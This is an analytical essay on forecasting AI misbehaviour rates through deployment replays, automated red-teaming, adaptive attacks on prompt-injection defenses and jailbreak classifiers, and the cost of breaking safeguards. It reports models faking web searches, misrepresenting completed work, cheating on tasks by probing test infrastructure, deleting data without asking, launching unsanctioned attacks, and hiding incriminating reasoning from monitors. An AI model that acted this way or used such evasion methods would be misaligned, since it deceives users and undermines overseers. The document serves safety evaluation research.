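OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the nine largest errors were all underestimates. Multiplying every forecast by four would have made it at least as high as the observed rate in every category except calculator hacking, but nobody could have known beforehand to use four.

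### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate had tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, while the forecast implied that the behavior would nearly disappear.

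Chance can't explain the miss. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in roughly 200,000 replays is about three cases, and the 95% upper limit from three cases is about 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, collected after release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

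r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

Only the conversations change in the first ratio on the right, and only the environment (the software and tools around the model) changes in the second. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This means the environment alone made the estimated rate of calculator hacking too low by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it.

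The change did not remove the problem. In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compares GPT-5.5's replays of its own conversations with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error from the environment was still a factor of 1.5, and several categories were off by more than chance would explain.

The factor of 2.5 for changes in the conversations is encouraging, but it comes from one upgrade between similar models. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would hold after a large change in what a model can do. Both replays in that comparison also used the same flawed environment. If the environment suppressed a behavior, the comparison could not fully show how much the new conversations would have encouraged it.

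Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models then. Williams and colleagues had sampled prefixes from long periods, and now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

### Rare failures and missing traffic

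A replay of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterward, but they have not tried this form of importance sampling over prefixes.

They did set an upper limit on how common any unknown kind of misalignment could be in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, and that their audit always finds a new kind if the sample contains at least ten examples of it. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an expected count of 20 in the sample of 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The audit found nothing new, so they concluded that no new kind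 was more common than that.

Little evidence supports the assumption about the audit. Only one new kind of misalignment appeared in the ChatGPT traffic the researchers studied, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on replays for that model, it detected the behavior, so running it before release would have revealed the problem. But calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1, and a rarer or subtler failure would be a harder test.

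The sample also leaves out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the developer interface or the coding agent Codex. It excludes all conversations from business accounts, OpenAI employees, and users who opted out of data sharing. This traffic is part of b, the untested share of OpenAI's overall traffic in the earlier formula, and the forecasts don't cover it. The omission is probably not random, since people who want to hide what they are asking have a reason to use Temporary Chat or opt out.

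Replaying old conversations cannot reveal failures that depend on a new ability. If a new model is the first that can operate a user's email, no old conversation contains the situations in which it might send the wrong message, so replaying more conversations or reweighting them would not help.

Comparing the forecast with real use cannot detect failures that the judges miss, because the same judges score both. Many of the judges also rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, so they will miss more if models learn to reason less openly.

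### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replays with WildChat, a set of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers let researchers publish these chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of three models, the team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

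The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judge could not see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

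This is surprisingly good for conversations more than two years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat prompts and in real use, even though the models in the original conversations did not show this behavior. Across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11.

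Forecasts for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the post's other results. The average error over all eight misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6, and six of those eight are agent-related, so their ordinary average cannot exceed about 4.5. Sheahan and Carroll describe the 37-fold figure as a ratio of "raw" errors, and a few categories with almost no flagged replies may have inflated it. The agent-related forecasts were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, which makes them a poor substitute for an agent's long series of actions.

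Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 classified replies to 10,000 prompts as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may carry a general safety signal that also predicts behavior in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, so that both methods measure the same everyday quality. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since any two measures on which newer models tend to do better will rank old and new models similarly.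 Under either explanation, the methods agree on how the models rank, but this gives no failure rates for the dangerous behavior that Petri looks for.

### How often models recognized the tests

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how much their replays looked like tests. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies, and separate copies of it served as detectors. One detector classified each conversation as real use or a test. Others searched the reasoning behind the replies for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, or for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

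| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times of real traffic | 0.84–76% |

Conventional tests were easy to spot, often because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations the detector mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* names tool errors and unexpectedly changed files as other triggers, in both real and replayed traffic.

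### Coding agents and later system cards

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, because the agent may read files, run programs and change databases hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

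The researchers tested the resulting simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the error rate was 42% in one later system card and 42.6% in another, so the simulations are good, but a strong model can still detect some difference.

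OpenAI has used replays in its system cards since then. From replayed ChatGPT conversations, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work in about 30% fewer replies than GPT-5.5, and it found no calculator hacking. From replays of employees' coding sessions, it predicted more severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored actual use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size. But it could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay software.

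The latest test covers 54,218 coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 53% lower, but given sampling error alone, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%.

Two other results make the comparison less certain. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The reduction was still 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain it. But the monitor relies on that reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it, according to the system card. Some of the reduction could therefore be misbehavior that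 the monitor now misses. Tests that judge actions do support a real improvement. In one, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target in 55% of runs and Astra never did.

Neither model triggered the monitor's highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, with no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000.

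## What automated red-teaming says about how often failures occur

Automated red-teaming searches for requests that make a new model fail, including requests no user has ever sent. One language model, the investigator, writes prompts, the tested model replies, and a judge scores the replies. This search can find failures far too rare to turn up when replaying a million past user conversations. But the share of prompts that cause failures is a rate under the investigator's attack distribution, which differs from the distribution of prompts that users write.

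### How an investigator learns

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, including questions meant to draw out training data and contact details. They also trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, using a classifier to supply the reward and a penalty to keep the model close to its state before this training.

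The penalty matters for what a success rate means. Let P(x) be the probability that the untrained writer gives to prompt x, Q(x) the probability after training, and s(x) the reward. Training of this kind tries to maximize

Σ Q(x) · s(x) − λ · Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(s(x)/λ)

This has the same form as the MHIS proposal for rare next-word predictions, with λ in place of T. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the untrained writer's prompts always causes a failure and earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn nothing. The success rate after ideal training is then:

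| Penalty λ | Share of prompts that cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% |

The tested model is identical in every row. Only the researchers' choice of λ has changed.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains investigator models to write prompts likely to produce a described behavior. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example, followed by a form of reinforcement learning that compares better and worse prompts. A further objective, based on the Frank-Wolfe optimization method, pushes each round to find different strategies. The investigators succeeded on 100% of a subset of AdvBench and made the tested model hallucinate 85% of the time. These are strong search results, but they don't measure how common such prompts are, because an investigator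 that always returned the same working prompt would also score 100%.

### From successes to a lower bound

Li and colleagues compare their training to Bayesian inference, and the comparison shows how a search could yield a frequency. Let P now be the stated target distribution, which could simply be the untrained writer's. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of prompts among failures is

P(x) · r(x) / p, where p = Σ P(x) · r(x)

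Here r(x) is the elicitation probability and p is the failure rate. If an investigator matched this distribution exactly, P(x) · r(x)/Q(x) would equal p for every prompt it wrote. Real investigators don't match it, but the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

ln p ≥ Σ Q(x) · ln[P(x) · r(x)/Q(x)]

The right-hand side gives a lower bound on the failure rate. An evaluator can estimate it by drawing prompts from the investigator, calculating each prompt's probability under both distributions, and sampling replies to measure r(x). A single prompt in Q that can never cause the failure makes the bound zero, so every prompt in Q must have some chance of causing it.

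Suppose P gives one group of prompts a total probability of one in a million, and each prompt in it causes the failure 20% of the time. An investigator that writes only these prompts, in the same proportions as P, gives a lower bound of one in five million on the overall failure rate. Suppose also that a second group, which the investigator never writes, has a total probability of one in 10,000 and the same 20% failure rate. The true failure rate is then about 100 times the bound. The bound is still correct, but drawing more prompts from this investigator will never raise it.

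Automated red-teaming can't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because that would require a limit on failures among prompts the investigator didn't write. A better investigator can raise the lower bound by finding more failures. If an investigator finds none, the lower bound stays at zero and the true rate could be anything.

*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, introduced a "propensity bound" for rare behaviors. The lab's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train investigator models to write realistic prompts, and has applied them to open-weight models including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. Realistic prompts are more plausible as user messages,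 but a bound on how often the behavior occurs among users also requires knowing how likely users are to send those prompts.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's later catalog of odd behaviors, shows how much depends on that probability. It reports over 1,300 patterns of behavior found by searching six open-weight models. One search method used the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and another generated and tested many prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. In a far more serious case, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide when a user described what his medical care was costing his family.

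The researchers grouped similar prompts and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behavior occurred. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. These are estimates of r(x), and using new replies avoids counting the lucky draw that first brought a prompt to the researchers' attention. They become bounds on deployment only when multiplied by the share of queries that match the pattern:

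| Rate on matching queries | If 1 query in 10 million matches | If 1 query in 100,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 1 failure per billion queries | at least 100 per billion |
| 100% | at least 100 per billion | at least 10,000 per billion |

The judge's false alarms can invalidate a lower bound by pushing it above the true rate. A search makes this worse because it looks for whatever the judge scores highly. An early version of the self-harm judge in *WeirdChat* counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful, and the search exploited errors like this. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human labels. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, is also one of the six tested models, so its verdicts on its own replies deserve an extra check.

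### The attacker's share of the success rate

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports how often trained investigators obtained dangerous information on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. One investigator trained with reinforcement learning never succeeded on a request about the drug MDMA, even with 32 attempts and the most lenient of six grading thresholds. The same kind of training on the nerve agent sarin gave success rates of 89% to 93% on a single attempt, depending on the threshold, and 100% within 32 attempts.

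The zeros could mean that the tested model was robust or that the investigator's training stalled. An investigator that never succeeds may receive no useful signal about where to look next, much like an unsafe copy trained only on whether a one-in-a-billion token appeared. Training is also random, partly because the investigator samples its prompts, so a second run can end with a different attack distribution.

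Feng and colleagues found on GPT-4.1-mini that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts, even when the tested model stays the same. A statement that an attack succeeds 30% of the time therefore needs to include the tested model, the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge.

The evaluator's choice of prompt can also change the failure rate, even without an attacker. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs under the baseline prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant failure. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt,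 but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one more case of cheating would raise its rate by more than four percentage points.

### Cheating rates on 25 chosen scenarios

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

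A nearly 80-fold difference on the same scenarios is strong evidence that the models differ. Small gaps are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The average gives each of the 25 scenarios a weight of 4%, however often similar tasks come up in real work. Suppose one model cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, while a second cheats in 0.8% of runs on every scenario. Both score 0.8%. If every real task resembles one of the 25 scenarios, but only one task in 10,000 resembles the scenario where the first model cheats, the first model cheats once in 50,000 real tasks and the second once in 125, a 400-fold difference.

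A different test can also reverse the ranking. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating, but they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions with human attackers, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once. Some of the others may have sent very few messages, so skill may not fully explain who succeeded.

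### Petri and the comparison of models

Petri, the auditing tool whose rankings agreed with those from WildChat, does not estimate how often failures occur. An automated agent holds multi-turn conversations with the tested model, using simulated users and tools, and the software then scores and summarizes them. Anthropic presented it as a way to explore a hypothesis about a model's behavior with minutes of hands-on work. Invented scenarios help with this because the auditor can create situations that no user log contains.

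The scenarios also change. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 of them in January, along with measures to stop models from recognizing the test. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor separately from the tested model, and an add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real standing instructions and the real software around it. A model's score could change between versions because of the new scenarios or the new auditor, so comparing two models fairly requires running both on the same version.

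Petri's companion tool, Bloom, does report a percentage, called the "elicitation rate". Anthropic defines it as the share of test conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for a behavior such as self-preservation, and used it to compare 16 models. Bloom generates these conversations to bring out the behavior, so the rate depends partly on how it generates them and partly on the cutoff of 7.

Which of two models fails more often can depend on the scenarios used to test them. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute used Petri to simulate cybersecurity evaluations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). To measure what the model would attempt, the institute had switched off the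 classifiers that normally block such activity. The two results can both be right, since most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack a software supply chain.

### Counting the failures seen once

Red-teamers also want to know whether further searching would find anything new. The Good-Turing estimate answers this from the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. If f₁ types have appeared once in n attempts, then

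chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ f₁/n

If 12 failure types each appeared exactly once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The reasoning is that if any one of the 10,000 attempts had come last, it would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had shown the same type, and 12 attempts meet that condition.

The estimate gives the combined probability of all the missing types, but not how many there are. For example, 0.12% could come from 1,200 types that each occur once in a million attempts. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If a reviewer decides that two of the 12 are the same behavior, that behavior has appeared twice, and the estimate drops to 0.10%.

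Software testers use this method in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats each new program behavior found in testing as a newly discovered species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate to measure residual risk, the probability that an attacker will discover a vulnerability that the tester did not. The paper limits this use to attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower.

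Likewise, in AI red-teaming, the 0.12% applies only if the same investigator keeps behaving the same way against the same model. An attacker writing in a language the investigator never tried might find a new failure on the first attempt. A different attacker's chance of finding a new failure on the next attempt is at most 0.12% plus the total variation distance between the two attack distributions, which nobody can measure for an unknown attacker.

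Treating any attempt as if it were the last also requires the attempts to be exchangeable, and in most automated searches they aren't, because each prompt depends on earlier results. Suppose an investigator finds a new type of failure once in every 100 exploratory prompts and follows each discovery with 20 variants that show the same failure. In 10,000 attempts it finds about 83 types, nearly all of them seen 21 times. Almost none has appeared exactly once, so the estimated rate of new types is close to zero, even though about one attempt in 120 still reveals one.

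A search that rewards variety makes the estimate of undiscovered failures too high. If only 12 types of failure exist, and the investigator finds each one once and then avoids it, the estimate is 0.12% even though nothing remains to be found. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how the investigator was trained.

Adaptive fuzzers also have this problem, because they keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and generate variations on them. In the main example in *STADS*, the bias was obvious during the first 48 hours of fuzzing but shrank over time. As discoveries become rarer, the fuzzer gets less new feedback, so its sampling changes less. Böhme's analysis shows that the bias vanishes in the limit, but he still recommends testing the estimator separately for each search technique.

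An investigator still being trained with reinforcement learning may never settle in this way, because each weight update changes the prompts it writes. The evaluator can avoid the bias by freezing the investigator, drawing a new set of independent prompts, and counting the types seen exactly once in that set. Types that appeared during training but not in the new set then count as undiscovered, so the result is the chance of finding a type new to that set, which can be higher than the chance of finding one never seen before.

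## Defenses that passed their own tests and failed against new attackers

Developers who find failures usually add a defense and test it with existing attacks. Several groups have retested such defenses with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defense and keeps revising their attempts. The failure rate often rises from near zero to above 90%, even though the system is the same.

### Twelve published defenses

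*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a language model fine-tuned to resist injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. An adaptive attack raised this to 96%.

Eight of the defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that comes with a set of fixed attacks. The table shows the share of 80 scenarios in which the benchmark's standard attack succeeded, then the share in which an automated search succeeded within 800 queries. MetaSecAlign appears as a column because it is itself a model.

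| Added defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
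| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The other four defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, so testing with it could not show whether any defense helped. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 80 scenarios give an upper limit of about 4% on its success rate. That limit is correct for the standard attack, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

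Part of the increase comes from the number of attempts, since the standard attack gets one try per scenario and the search gets up to 800. If every attempt on undefended GPT-5 Mini had the same one-in-577 chance of success, 80 single attempts would probably all fail, but 800 attempts per scenario would break 75% of the scenarios. The typical successful scenario would then take about 270 attempts, whereas the search typically took 58. This suggests that the search was improving its attempts, although easy scenarios could also explain some of the speed. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that many jailbreak comparisons do not control for such differences in budget.

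Against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, the search's success rate also rose from 76% with no information about the defense to 95% with full information.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants collectively broke every scenario. The search succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted. A scenario counted as broken by people if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

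Often only a tiny share of individual submissions succeeded, such as 1.1% when MELON protected GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. In 17 of 30 comparisons, submissions succeeded more often with a defense than without one, though the defenses probably did not make the models more vulnerable. The competition rewarded the shortest working prompt, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shortened versions, which would raise the success rate.

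The results don't show that every possible defense fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the system fixes its plan before reading untrusted material, because their design would make attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems work only for a limited set of tasks. Filters can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. With PIGuard, Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

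### What "none found" meant for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set, and that nobody found one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public challenge that followed.

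| | Invited exercise | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Questions | ten, on all four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

No one cleared all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

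The two results are largely consistent. If each active participant in the invited exercise counts as one independent trial, no successes in 183 trials put the upper limit on the success rate at 1.6%. In the public challenge, one participant in 339 succeeded, or 0.3%. At that rate, all 183 participants would fail 58% of the time. The invited exercise was therefore evidence that few such people would succeed, but it did not show that no universal jailbreak existed. Even one success matters to a developer, because others can copy it. At a rate of one in 339, a thousand similar attackers would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

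The comparison is rough because the defense and the feedback changed along with the attackers. The invited exercise used a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use. The public challenge gave participants faster feedback through an automated grader. Anthropic notes that real attackers would not have this grader, and that in normal operation the company could investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers.

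The definition of success also left out serious partial failures. In nine of the 113 reports from the invited exercise, the guarded model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in part that universal jailbreaks are the greater danger because a non-expert needs reliable help with most steps of a complex process. They also believe that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied.

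In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the earlier design with three successors. They count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
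|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The two-stage version is the clearest example of a defense that failed when the attackers changed. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the program found several, with substantial effort and automated tools, which shows that the bounty result depended on who took part.

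The production version has the lowest rate, after about 1,736 hours of testing, but it also had the fewest queries. Even if it were no better than the earlier design, there would be a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries and a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The evidence is weaker still because these calculations treat queries as independent, and one person's successive attempts are not. However, the later programs offered larger rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, which may have made the attackers stronger. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* carefully states that no red-teamer "has yet discovered" a universal jailbreak.

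### A superhuman Go program and its repairs

Go offers a cleaner test because each game has a clear winner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They also lost to human amateurs, so a rating based on ordinary play would not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

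In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the original adversary's winning strategy. The updated program learned to beat that adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries that beat the update. They also tried their own defense, which alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries from earlier rounds.

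The table gives results for several newly trained adversaries. A visit is one step of the search that KataGo performs before a move, and the researchers consider its play superhuman at 64 visits. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
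| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. A third repair, replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type, also failed to remove the weakness.

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat when it searched longer, and the new adversaries won less often than the original one had against the unrepaired program. But the May 2024 version, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost most games to the adversary trained against it. They had expected Go to be a favorable case for defense, since its rules limit an attacker's choices on each turn far more than a system that accepts any text does.

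### Why a rate under fixed attacks is not a bound

An attack success rate is the average elicitation probability, r(x), over the inputs the attacker sends. Testing with fixed attacks measures this average for one distribution of inputs. An adaptive attacker changes the distribution to maximize the average, ideally by sending only the input with the highest r(x). The maximum success rate is therefore the largest value of r(x), which remains unknown even if r(x) = 0 for every input sampled in a test.

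The total variation distance limited the error when ordinary users changed their behavior, but it gives no useful limit when attackers adapt. An attacker who moves to inputs the test never sampled makes that distance close to 1, and the bound then allows any failure rate. Forecasts that assume attackers don't adapt have the same problem.

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs to find a rare failure. Multilevel splitting reaches a one-in-a-billion failure through nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. An attacker who could tell which attempts came closer might pass each stage in about ten tries and reach the failure in about 90, instead of a billion. Real attacks rarely divide so neatly, but rarity under random sampling still gives little protection against someone who can measure progress.

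Training against known attacks can make the test even less informative. The training lowers r(x) on those attacks and perhaps on similar ones, so rerunning them mainly shows that the training worked on its own examples. Because of such training, KataGo's final version almost always beat the earlier adversaries, but it lost to the next one.

### Cost to break

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defense could be broken at all. Real attackers have limited skill, time and access, and a company can ban them. A defense that can be broken with enough effort may still stop most of them, so measuring that effort can be more useful than measuring a success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) connects this effort to the "work factor" in classical security, which is the computing effort needed to break a system whose design the attacker knows.

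The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this effort in expert time. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no result would not distinguish between them. For biological misuse, however, one system took an expert 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The time also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

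*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures cost in dollars, as the expected spending before an attacker finds a universal jailbreak. It rates safeguards as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. The attacker works through a given pool of candidate jailbreaks one at a time. In the simplest version of this calculation, each candidate costs c to test and a share q of them work, so

expected cost = c / q

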